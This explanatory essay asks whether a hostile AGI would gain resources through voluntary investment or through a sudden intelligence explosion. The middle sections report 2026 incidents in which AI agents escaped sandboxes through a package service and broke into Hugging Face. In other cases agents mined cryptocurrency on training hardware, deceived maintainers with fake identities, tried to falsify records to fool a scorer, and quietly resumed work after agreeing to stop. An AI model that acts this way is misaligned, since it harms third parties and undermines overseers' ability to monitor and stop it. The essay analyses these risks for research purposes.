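# Would an AGI be given its resources, and would a breakout need a sudden threshold?

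## The argument and the account it opposes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same definition and notes that it applies to performance on tasks rather than the pursuit of goals. Writers on AI risk have long asked how an AGI whose goals clashed with human ones could gain power over people. One answer is that the AI suddenly improves itself inside a laboratory, unnoticed, and then escapes. A rival answer is that investors, firms and ordinary users give the AI what it needs, step by step, because it is useful and profitable.

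If the rival answer is right, an AI could become powerful without a hidden leap in ability. Showing that such a leap is improbable would require a separate argument.

### The laboratory account

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that machines would eventually become clever enough to improve their own intelligence. Each improvement would help them find the next, and people would soon be far behind. Good called this the intelligence explosion, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it is now called takeoff.

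The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in *Superintelligence* (2014). The first phase begins once the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and by its end the AI is far more intelligent than any person. The AI then secretly plans how to achieve its long-term goals, and may hide its intentions from its programmers so that they don't shut it down. In the last phase it is so capable that it no longer needs to hide, and it acts openly.

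Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one. Unless the leading projects have joined forces beforehand, he expects one of them to go through the transition alone and gain a decisive strategic advantage, his term for an advantage large enough to permit complete world domination.

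Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, puts more weight on suddenness. He thinks an AI might make a huge jump in intelligence after it reaches a threshold of criticality, and he compares this to nuclear fission. Physicists in 1933 needed hours or weeks to split a handful of nuclei, and Lord Rutherford dismissed atomic power as moonshine, but a self-sustaining chain reaction keeps splitting nuclei without that effort. In Yudkowsky's scenario, which he calls "FOOM", a single project's abilities rapidly outpace those of the rest of the world.

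The AI-risk researcher Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, condenses all this into what he calls the classic takeover. An AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers, goes through an intelligence explosion and escapes to the internet. It secretly gathers influence and resources, then strikes. Sotala also points out that acquiring those resources is an awkward step, because the developers want to keep the AI under control, so it must get whatever it needs either under their constant supervision or while evading them.

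### What an AI needs from outside

The difficulty matters because intelligence alone is not enough. An AI is software, and software can't run without compute, which means the processing power used to train and run AI systems and the hardware that supplies it. Brian Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* gives the example of AIXI(tl), a program described by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that is in theory an optimal general intelligence. Most AI researchers don't expect it to lead to AGI, because running it would take an astronomical amount of computation. A better algorithm reduces the amount of hardware needed but can't eliminate the need for it.

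*Have you considered the quantity of inference silicon required?*, a forum comment, gives a rough estimate of what the hardware for an AGI might cost. If one AGI needs 250 machines, each with 16 specialised chips at $25,000 a chip, the chips alone cost $100 million. If the system does the work of ten exceptionally able people, that is $10 million per person, which is only slightly better value than training humans by the comment's estimate. The inputs are guesses and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Still, the example shows why a first AGI need not change very much until somebody pays for many more copies, or for much cheaper ones.

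An AI that wanted faster chips would have to get them made, which takes capital, meaning money and the productive things it buys, such as factories, data centres and power stations. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, observes that as long as the AI needs people to produce better hardware, their pace limits its own, and that a rapid explosion in speed would therefore require a largely automated hardware industry.

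An important exception arises if hardware develops ahead of software, which Sotala calls a hardware overhang. The world may then already contain a great deal of cheap computing power that nobody yet knows how to use well, and the first efficient algorithm for general intelligence could run as thousands or millions of copies almost at once. An AGI would still need compute, but it might not need a long period of investment.

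### The argument in four premises

On the rival account, the AI has no need to steal compute, money or authority. Their owners let the AI use them because they expect to gain, which is called voluntary provision in this report.

In Sotala's account, a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the machine costs less than the salary, and often the machine is also faster and makes fewer errors. Narrow AI, built for one kind of task, needs major changes before it can do another, which limits how far automation can go. A system that could learn many kinds of work without being rebuilt would avoid much of the expense of those changes. As automation spreads, the remaining tasks are those that require adaptability, so firms have more to gain from building general systems and handing control to them.

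Tomasik reports an argument by the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall that an AI trying to improve itself into a world superpower would have to outpace the entire world economy. Hall argues that it would do much better to specialise, sell its services and buy what it lacks, which is how most people acquire wealth and power. Tomasik adds that one of the best ways for an AI to spread would be to become a product that many people want to install.

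The argument can be set out as follows.

1. Gaining power over the world takes far more resources than a small closed project has.
2. AI is valuable before it is dangerous, so people will pay to expand it.
3. Some of those resources will pass under the AI's practical control.
4. The process is therefore gradual and largely visible.

In the first premise, a closed project is one that keeps its main improvements to itself instead of selling or publishing them. The premise comes chiefly from the economist Robin Hanson, who asks in a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, how one such project could possibly innovate faster than everyone else combined. Size here is relative to everyone else, so a billion-dollar laboratory is small if the task needs a trillion dollars' worth of other people's work, and large if a clever algorithm and some rented servers would be enough.

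The second premise is that AI becomes economically valuable before it can do great harm, and that the gap is long enough for large investments to arrive. If an AI became valuable and dangerous in the same month, investors would not have that time.

The third premise also requires the AI to control its resources, which is a stronger claim than it may seem. A company can make an AI more capable by spending any amount on chips for it, yet keep the power to decide every use of them. The argument works only if decisions pass to the AI in practice, whatever the contracts say. Sotala lists several ways this could happen, from competitive pressure to an official adviser whose advice nobody dares to reject.

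The fourth premise is an inference from the other three, and it is the weakest part of the argument as it stands. It combines two claims, that the process is gradual and that people can see it, and either can be true without the other. Tomasik imagines governments taking over AI research, as in the Manhattan Project, and keeping the results secret. He expects that even then research teams would add abilities in small steps, so progress would be gradual but hidden from outsiders. It is also possible for outsiders to see the spending, such as a new data centre, but not the ability it produces. Sarma and colleagues point out that rapid gains could occur inside laboratories before the results reach the economy, with outsiders learning little until a laboratory decides to deploy them.

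Gradual provision also need not continue once it has begun. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises recent scenarios of gradual loss of control for leaving out opposition. He examines two in detail, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, and finds that their feedback loops only make matters worse and that nobody in them organises, resists or reverses course. Jedlička expects people to respond to what they believe AI is about to do, and he argues that their responses could redirect, reverse or suddenly break off the process. He describes his historical comparisons as mainly heuristic, so they give no estimate of how likely any of this is. The objection is still a good one, because premises 1 to 3 describe incentives, and people sometimes act against their incentives. It also suggests that a sudden break could come from society even if the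 technology improved smoothly.

### A weak and a strong conclusion

Suppose the premises are broadly right. The weak conclusion is that an AI could gain great power without a sudden hidden threshold, because people could give it that power. The strong conclusion is that such a threshold is unlikely.

A hypothetical case shows how the weak conclusion can be true while the strong one is false. Over fifteen years, firms and governments turn over freight, payrolls, power grids and pension funds to AI systems, until they can no longer take them back. The systems improve steadily and their makers hide nothing, so the AIs gain power without a hidden threshold. But the revenue also pays for larger and larger research runs at the leading laboratory. Suppose that AI research will begin to accelerate itself within days once it reaches a certain amount of compute, and that the laboratory will very probably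 reach that amount out of public view. The weak conclusion is still true, since the AIs would have had their power anyway, but the strong conclusion is false, partly because voluntary provision paid for the compute.

Sotala says that his sudden and gradual scenarios do not exclude each other. An AI could make slow gains for years and later find a way to multiply the power it already had. More broadly, he claims that an AI could gain a decisive advantage by any one of several routes, so identifying a second route does not make the first any harder.

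The strong conclusion could also be true while the weak one is false. If owners kept firm control of everything they lent to AI systems, premise 3 would fail, and a hidden leap might then be the only way for an AI to gain power. If that leap were also very improbable, probably no AI would take power.

So voluntary provision does not establish the strong conclusion. That conclusion needs grounds for thinking either that a closed project could not get far ahead unseen, which is Hanson's subject, or that abilities rise without large jumps. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues for the second in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), on the grounds that somebody will probably build a slightly worse version first. Provision may help somewhat, because a project that leaps ahead would gain less if many rival firms already owned strong AI systems. But this is a reason to think that a leap would matter less,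 and only indirectly a reason to think that it will not happen.

### Who leans which way, and what "gradual" means

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the sudden version in 2008, when they shared a blog, with Yudkowsky defending it and Hanson arguing against it. The exchange later became a book. When Bostrom's book appeared, Hanson complained that Bostrom assumed an explosion more than he argued for one. Tomasik long leaned towards Yudkowsky's view, but changed his mind in 2014 after a friend pressed him on the limits of computing power. He now thinks a "soft" takeoff, spread across society, is pretty likely, but does not rule out a sudden one. Christiano also favors the gradual view, while Sotala declines to pick one route. Sarma and colleagues describe another position, that shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight hold progress back even after AI can do research by itself, so a decade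 or more might pass between full automation of research and superintelligence.

The word "gradual" can mislead newcomers, because it describes the shape of the path and says little about its speed. Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, as Sarma and colleagues report it, is that the world economy doubles in four years before it first doubles in one. Hanson put the current doubling time at about fifteen years, so even in the "slow" case the economy doubles nearly four times as fast as it does now, and growth then speeds up further. A forum post titled *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* tentatively predicts that a smooth takeoff would take less calendar time on average than an abrupt one. In a smooth takeoff, weaker systems earn money and help with research before AGI arrives, and both make it arrive sooner.

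Whether a gradual takeoff would be safe is more contested. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would be reasonably safe because people would have time to coordinate and to solve the problem of giving AI acceptable goals. But his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, while Christiano's might take only a few years. In a passage quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if machines don't plot against people, small increases in their ability could be enough to make people lose their influence, as machines become the more competitive choice in work, decisions, art and even companionship. Sotala's gradual scenario ends similarly. People know that letting AIs run things is risky, but by then a great deal depends on the AIs, and the AIs are still profitable.

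## What counts as a breakout

In the laboratory account, an AI escapes after it has become far more intelligent than the people who run it. In 2026, several AI agents (AI systems that take a series of actions with little human help) got past the limits of their tests without any known intelligence explosion. Newspapers wrote that AI had broken out or gone rogue. Whether these cases count against the laboratory account depends on what the agents did. Broadly, a breakout is any case in which an AI gets past the limits its operators set, but people use the word for at least five narrower events, some much more serious than others.

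### Five events

Developers usually test risky abilities in a sandbox, a software environment with no direct route to the internet or to the company's other systems. An AI leaves confinement when it gets past the sandbox's barriers. Breaking into someone else's system is a separate event. An AI with an ordinary internet connection could break into a bank's computers without ever having been confined, and an AI that left its sandbox might only read public web pages.

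Surviving outside the developer's reach is harder. An agent that gets onto the internet still runs on its developer's machines, so it stops when they stop. To continue without them, it would need other hardware and a copy of its weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model.

Taking resources without permission means using compute, money, data or passwords in ways their owner has not allowed. An AI can do this without leaving the computers it runs on. Lasting power is influence that people can't readily take back, and Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case.

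Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, divides such activity slightly differently, into breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in is unauthorised access to a system, by technical means or trickery. Sourbut points out that human criminals do this all the time, at a cost of trillions of dollars a year, and that the damage is largely manageable. Breaking out corresponds to leaving a confined environment, and full escape to surviving outside the developer's reach. Insider infiltration is best understood as a case with no barrier to cross, in which an AI has a trusted position inside an organisation and uses its access against the organisation's wishes. The scheme has no separate type for taking resources or gaining lasting power, but they need separate treatment here because the dispute is about how an AI could get them.

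In October 2026, Sourbut wrote that breaking in and breaking out had already happened. He considered full escape and insider infiltration still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

Whether an AI broke out also depends on what kind of limit it crossed. The limit may be a working barrier, an instruction, or only the operators' assumption that something won't happen. It is clearly a breakout only if the AI got past a working barrier. If the operators left the internet open by accident, or opened it on purpose to make the AI more useful, the AI may do a great deal of harm online without escaping from anything.

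### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the test would show the models' full ability. The models had no direct access to the internet, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service, and they used that service to reach the internet.

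In its technical report on the incident (August 2026), OpenAI traces the behaviour to training in May. An agent couldn't open the online files it needed for a spreadsheet task, and it tried to get out through the package service but failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an internal team noticed some of this at about the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' heavy use made the service unavailable, so OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. A day later agents had found a new way onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

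The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's live systems, downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and gained administrator-level access to parts of its computing infrastructure. They went from a foothold on one machine to that level of access in less than 13 hours. They took nearly all of this without permission, although people had made it easier. OpenAI had supplied the package service and a shared login, and the first Hugging Face passwords the agents used were ones users had left exposed on the public internet.

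Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July but did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day, about a week after the attack ended and nearly eight weeks after agents first got onto the internet through the package service. The alert came from a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had seen parts of the pattern much earlier without understanding what they meant, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

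The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made a stronger claim. In a talk reported in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, he said that the agents which broke into Hugging Face then came back and took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. OpenAI's report supports some of this. On 19 July agents gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research machines, and the company had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. But OpenAI attributes that takeover to agents running a different internal model, which had found keys that earlier agents left behind. In one way this is more troubling than the same agents returning, because the access outlasted the agents that first obtained it.

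Nothing OpenAI has published points to a sudden rise in ability beforehand. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. When OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had become more common as training went on. Some attempts succeeded and earned a reward, which made further attempts more likely. This is evidence that the tendency built up during training, but it comes from the developer and covers only part of one run, so it can't rule out a jump in some particular skill.

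The tasks also explain a lot of the agents' behaviour. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, many of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that agents were over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and surrounding software that its ordinary ChatGPT users get. If changing the set-up can make that much difference, the attack can't have depended on ability alone.

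A group of agents can, however, become more capable within hours while the underlying model stays the same. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days, and about 700 joined the attack. Together they reached milestones that no single agent could have reached. This change was abrupt, but it wasn't the self-improvement that Good and Yudkowsky described, and it required many copies that OpenAI was already paying to run.

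### Internet access by mistake and on purpose

In several other cases, the models did not have to escape a sandbox, because Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, had mistakenly left them with access to the internet. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations, and an OpenAI model found login details and used them to operate a real website. Of the cases known by early August 2026, Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* counts only the Hugging Face attack as a breakout.

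Meta later reported a similar case. According to CultureAI, a security company, a misconfiguration on the tester's side gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model then exploited a flaw in another organisation's service. Meta learned of this afterwards from Irregular.

In these cases the testers unintentionally gave the models internet access, and the models then took access to other people's systems themselves. It is less clear that the models crossed any limit they could have recognised. Molige (2026), in *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, separates flaws that models exploited from configuration errors that left the internet open while the models were told they were in a simulation. A model that believes it is in a simulation may treat a real company as part of the exercise. The company suffers the same intrusion whatever the model believes, but the episode is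 weaker evidence about whether the model would defy a limit it understood.

Detection was slow here too. Transformer reports that every case it discusses took at least several days to detect, and some took weeks or months. Judging by the accounts, the attacks did not require an extraordinary new ability. The OpenAI model appears to have used a basic security flaw, and the Meta case did not involve a sophisticated attack.

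The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access when it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It did so because it is hard to find out what a model can do in the world without letting it act there. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to win approval for the code. When somebody pointed out that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

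Mint's *A user’s guide to the universe of rogue AI bots* adds that the model reasoned that waiting a few minutes before posting from a false account would be more believable. It also sent emails meant to trick people into clicking malicious links. Another agent in the institute's tests found that a second agent was using its access to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The first agent left a file proposing rules so that both could continue. The arrangement held for a while, and then one locked the other out.

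These agents sought the trust of strangers, which the institute could not have given them. They did not break out, because they already had outside access. The excuse that they thought the setting was a simulation is also weaker here, because at one point an agent carried on after realising that it was on the real GitHub. The institute said this was the first time it had seen the risks of autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. This might reflect a new ability, but it might equally reflect a test in which agents had real people to deceive. The published accounts do not describe a sudden improvement beforehand.

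### ROME and the mining of cryptocurrency

ROME is an AI agent from a research group linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. It is a useful comparison with the other cases because it took compute, the resource that matters most in the argument about voluntary provision. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, describes the three systems the group used to train it. One manages the training, another runs many sandboxed environments in which the agent can practise, and the third handles what the agent sees and does as it works through a task.

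Meyer's *When AI Goes Rogue* describes the incident second-hand. One morning the engineers found many security alerts, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining (using computing power to earn digital money). They first assumed there was a human intruder, but the activity came from ROME. Nobody had instructed it to mine, and it had also opened a hidden connection from its test environment to an outside computer.

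The agent diverted some of the hardware already in place for ROME's training to another purpose. This was a misuse of resources it had been given, somewhat like an employee running a private business on the firm's machines. The hidden connection was a breakout in the narrow sense, though a small one. We know from the alerts when the engineers noticed, but not when the mining began, so it is hard to say how long detection took.

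ROME did all of this without an intelligence explosion. It was trained with a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and the ones that earn reward become more likely. The episode is limited evidence, though, because mining cryptocurrency on a training cluster is far short of having a bank account and spending the proceeds on more chips, and Meyer describes no such use of the money.

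### What has come to light since

The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI disclosed six more instances of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September. Hindustan Times' *AI security needs to get much more robust*, an editorial on that month's disclosures, describes an agent that used a loophole to leave its sandbox and consult a public chatbot, unauthorised access to data on US government websites, and an agent that agreed to stop when a researcher told it to and then quietly resumed. If these accounts are right, breaking out of a sandbox was not an isolated event.

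The journalist Eoin Higgins disputes part of this in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (2026). He argues that OpenAI's agents did something unexpected when they accessed Australian and US government databases, but that nobody appears to have restricted them from doing it. He infers this partly from a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a review of the agents' internet access, which is rather weak evidence. But the distinction between doing something unexpected and breaking a restriction is a good one, and it also separates Irregular's cases from the Hugging Face attack. Higgins's objection doesn't apply to the agent that escaped through a loophole or the one that had agreed to stop.

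In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. This was a step towards taking data from the inside and perhaps the nearest thing so far to insider infiltration, but it does not count as infiltration because the agent never ran the scripts. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to make its models resist manipulation.

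### Whether motive matters

Many commentators think that talk of rogue AI is misleading, because the agents were doing what their tests asked. Mint's *OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face* holds that the models were pursuing goals set by the tests, not rebelling. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who had helped write the company's technical account and found that the agent behaved somewhat cautiously and wasn't trying to break things. Schneier and Raghavan's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (Schneier on Security, 2026) compares such agents to the genies of folklore, who grant a wish exactly as worded. An agent asked to save money on a phone plan might cancel the plan.

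I think this view is mostly right about where the behaviour came from, but the summary OpenAI published with its report calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The task was to exploit a particular flaw, but the agents pursued a passing score. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's report puts more weight on a search for answers. The agents believed that the scorer would read their records and reject a solution obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify those records. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check.

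Some of what the agents did is also hard to describe as work on an assigned task. Agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was out of scope, and some put their own task at risk by running experiments to gain information for the group. These findings deserve a little caution, because the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read an enormous number of records. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' account, though they say that, apart from redactions they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

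The main reply is that motive doesn't settle whether the limits held. A sandbox is meant to contain an agent whatever it is trying to do, and this one failed. Transformer's article calls the thought that the models didn't mean it "cold comfort" once something bad has happened. The laboratory account also requires only an AI that gathers resources as a means to its goals, not one that hates its makers, and an agent that breaks into a company to improve a test score has done this on a small scale. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, considers the incident the clearest warning shot so far that AI is approaching dangerous levels of agency and intelligence. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls it a major warning shot on her blog Planned Obsolescence.

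Motive matters more for predicting what might happen next. An agent that wants a passing score has less reason than one with a long-term goal to copy itself elsewhere or build up money for later, because it has little use for its freedom once the test is over. The cases of 2026 are therefore better evidence about whether AI systems can get past barriers than about whether they would try to stay out.

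### Which events have occurred

The table sets the main cases against the five events.

| Event | Hugging Face | Access by mistake | UK institute | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a confined environment | Yes | No, the internet was open | No, testers gave access | Yes, on Meyer's account |
| Breaking into someone else's system | Yes | Yes | Attempted | No clear case |
| Taking resources without permission | Yes | Yes, login details and access | No clear case | Yes, compute |
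| Surviving outside the developer's reach | Not observed | Not observed | Not observed | Not observed |
| Gaining lasting power | Not observed | Not observed | Not observed | Not observed |

AI systems have already left confined environments, broken into other people's systems and taken resources without permission, all without a takeoff. The models were more capable than their predecessors, but nobody has shown that a sudden leap preceded any of these events. Nobody has yet observed a full escape, successful insider infiltration or lasting power. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could end the episode by shutting down its own machines. It had stopped all work with the research model by 25 July, and the two companies could cancel the stolen passwords and rebuild what the agents had altered.

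A United Nations panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that definition, OpenAI failed to direct or constrain its agents for some weeks, but it was able to stop them once it understood what was happening. Stopping them therefore depended on detecting the problem, and Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. If so, the empty rows of the table are slightly less reassuring than they look, since an AI running quietly on rented servers might be hard to find.

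These cases give some direct support to the weak conclusion of the argument about thresholds. An AI doesn't need a sudden leap to break out, and an account in which escape has to wait for superintelligence is wrong on that point. The cases leave open whether full escape or lasting power would require a sudden leap. They also count against the rival argument's fourth premise, that the process will be largely visible. The behaviour of OpenAI's research model developed over weeks of training inside a laboratory, in a system the public had never used, and the company's leaders did not see its significance until another company had been attacked.

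## Whether a closed project could outgrow the world unseen

The first premise of the argument for gradual provision concerns a small closed project, whereas OpenAI is a large company with customers and investors. Hanson argued that a small closed project could not outgrow the world, starting from an imaginary business plan.

### UberTool and Engelbart

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the book of their 2008 exchange, opens with a post in which Hanson asks readers to imagine they are venture capitalists being asked to fund a firm called UberTool. The firm has picked a set of tools that help improve one another, as faster chips run better design software, which produces faster chips. It plans to spend millions improving these tools rapidly. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main advances for its own toolmakers until its costs are so low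 that it can "suddenly burst out" and dominate most industries.

Hanson accepts that tools improve one another and that this contributes to economic growth. But he thinks bursts of such improvement usually run out quickly, and he counts no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Success would be worth so much to UberTool that even a tiny chance of it might justify investing, but he asks what could convince an investor that the firm has even that chance.

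The closest real case he knows of is that of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at thinking, and so better at building computer tools. His team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. He understood very early what computers could do, and his skilled team was making tools for making tools. Engelbart never claimed that his team would take over the world, and it did not come close to doing so. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

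Hanson doesn't think Engelbart was missing some crucial insight. He thinks even a look at modern software would not have helped Engelbart much, because a useful tool also depends on thousands of small insights. These usually come from a large community of builders and users, most of which a closed project lacks.

Engelbart's career is an imperfect test of the UberTool plan, because he demonstrated his inventions in public instead of keeping them secret. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that a long head start in tools for making tools need not grow.

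### The argument against a local explosion

In 2014 Hanson returned to the subject on Overcoming Bias and described what he calls a local explosion. In this scenario, one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources builds a machine that usually loses to a single person with ordinary tools. Within weeks, the machine can easily take over the world. Hanson finds it plausible that machines will eventually beat people at nearly every mental task and that economic growth will speed up a great deal, but he doubts that so much of the growth could happen in one place.

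To take over the world, a project must grow faster than the world does, so Hanson asks how it could out-innovate everyone else combined. A project that does a thousandth of the world's useful research must become more than 999 times as productive to overtake the rest, even if the rest become no more productive.

Hanson thinks feedback doesn't solve the problem. Better software makes it easier to write better software, but this also happens outside the project. If the effect is nearly as strong there, the project gains little on its rivals.

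A team that finds an improvement usually sells access to it, which pays for the next project and lets other people build on the result. A closed project keeps its gains from rivals, but it gives up that revenue and the improvements others would have made.

Hanson thinks one brilliant discovery could not make up for all this, because intelligence has no single part for such a discovery to improve. To him, "intelligence" means being good at many mental tasks, each of which uses many specialised parts, or modules. A machine that was far better at innovation in general would need better versions of thousands of modules. He compares the idea of one project inventing superintelligence to a blacksmith in the year 1000 forging "industry" by himself. In nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson also never saw the choice among reasonable overall designs make a huge difference.

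A reader's comment under the post objects that some great changes come from reorganising what already exists. Malcolm McLean, for example, invented neither ships nor trucks, but he transformed world trade by treating the container as the unit of transport. This example supports the objection less than it seems to, because ports and ships had to change before containers could transform trade, and McLean's competitors could see what he was doing and copy it.

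Hanson allows one exception, for software copies of particular human brains. An almost-working copy isn't very useful, so he can see how the first working one might bring a sudden gain. In 2014 he wrote that software might rival human abilities in centuries, and twelve years later AI systems were producing research mathematics. This is a reason to trust his judgement about the difficulty of AI somewhat less, but his comparison of rates does not depend on when AI rivals human abilities.

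### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky agrees that Engelbart would have failed if he had tried the UberTool plan, but for a different reason. Engelbart's tools helped with the visible parts of intellectual work and left the thinking to the same human brains. If fighting the typewriter took only a tenth of the effort Engelbart thought it did, an expected gain of 20% would turn out to be 2%. A project also gains little from speeding up its own research if most of the advances it uses come from outside. If a firm produces 1% of the advances it uses, making its researchers 50% more productive speeds up its progress by only 0.5%.

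Yudkowsky thinks an AI that improved itself would escape both limits. Its improvements would apply to its own thinking, and if it could do the work of outside engineers, it would no longer have to wait for them. People could not make full use of the same improvements, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. This challenges Hanson's premise that feedback works nearly as well outside a project as inside it. Hanson replied that many important innovations widen the range of things people can deliberately improve, yet changes in the growth rate have been very rare. He asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as feeding back on themselves.

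Yudkowsky's reply is strong for an AI that already does nearly all the research. It is weaker for the earlier stage, when people still use AI as a tool, because the developer can sell the tool and so speed up everyone else's research too.

Yudkowsky's second reply appeals to human history. When Hanson brought up Engelbart, Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart differed from the two earlier cases in which something did take over the world, apparently meaning the origin of life and the rise of human intelligence. In *New report*, the announcement of a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky treats the growth of our ancestors' brains as evidence that extra brain became increasingly valuable, presumably because the wiring improved. This challenges Hanson's premise that a far more capable mind needs thousands of separate improvements. If a modest change to a primate brain was enough for humans to dominate other animals,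 a modest change to an AI might also have very large effects.

Hanson has an answer in a passage of *The Age of Em*, reproduced in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. He thinks humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture, and that this plausibly has a threshold effect, so a small difference in the brain was enough. If he is right, a project that refuses to share gives up what made humans powerful. However, a project that runs thousands of copies of an AI has its own population, and the copies can learn from one another, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board. The human precedent is therefore a problem for Hanson even on his own account of it, but it offers little support for a takeover within weeks, since the human takeover took many thousands of years.

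Yudkowsky also questioned whether an AI would have to earn its resources. He raised the possibility of an AI that takes over all the poorly defended computing power on the internet and then defends it against other AIs. Such an AI would need no customers, so Hanson's premise about lost revenue would not apply.

By 2016 Hanson had included theft in his definition. In the passage Muehlhauser reproduces, the small team must become better than the whole world at some combination of stealing and innovating, while the world works to protect itself. AI agents have already taken access and compute without permission, but none is known to have secured a lasting supply. Stolen computing power is usually scattered, and its owners can switch it off, so it would probably be a poor substitute for a data centre. Yudkowsky is right that revenue isn't strictly necessary, but theft would have to bring in a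 great deal to replace it.

The two men also disagree about how much a small lead matters. Hanson thinks that leaked information and shared technical standards keep competitors close together. Yudkowsky replies that a close race can still end in a wide gap. He imagines a state that is one day ahead of the others in simulating human researchers. If the simulations run ten thousand times faster than people, an hour gives them about a year of working time, which they spend making themselves faster still. Yudkowsky says he doesn't believe in this particular future, but it illustrates why a lead of a few weeks is only mildly reassuring if that might be long enough for several more advances.

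So far, events have supported Hanson's doubt that a small secret team could outgrow the world. The strongest AI systems of 2026 came from companies that sell products and spend more than any hidden team could raise. His argument is harder to make about those companies.

### A large developer that keeps its best model inside

A large developer can sell one model to the public while its own researchers use a stronger one. It loses some sales by keeping the stronger model back, but customers are already paying for the weaker one. UberTool sold a few minor patents, whereas this developer sells a major product and can spend the proceeds on compute.

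A company that already does a fifth of the relevant research needs to become only a little more than four times as productive to overtake everyone else combined, if their productivity doesn't change. In practice it will rise too, because rivals can often use the company's released model in their own work. The company's private advantage therefore comes from how much better the model it keeps is than the one it sells.

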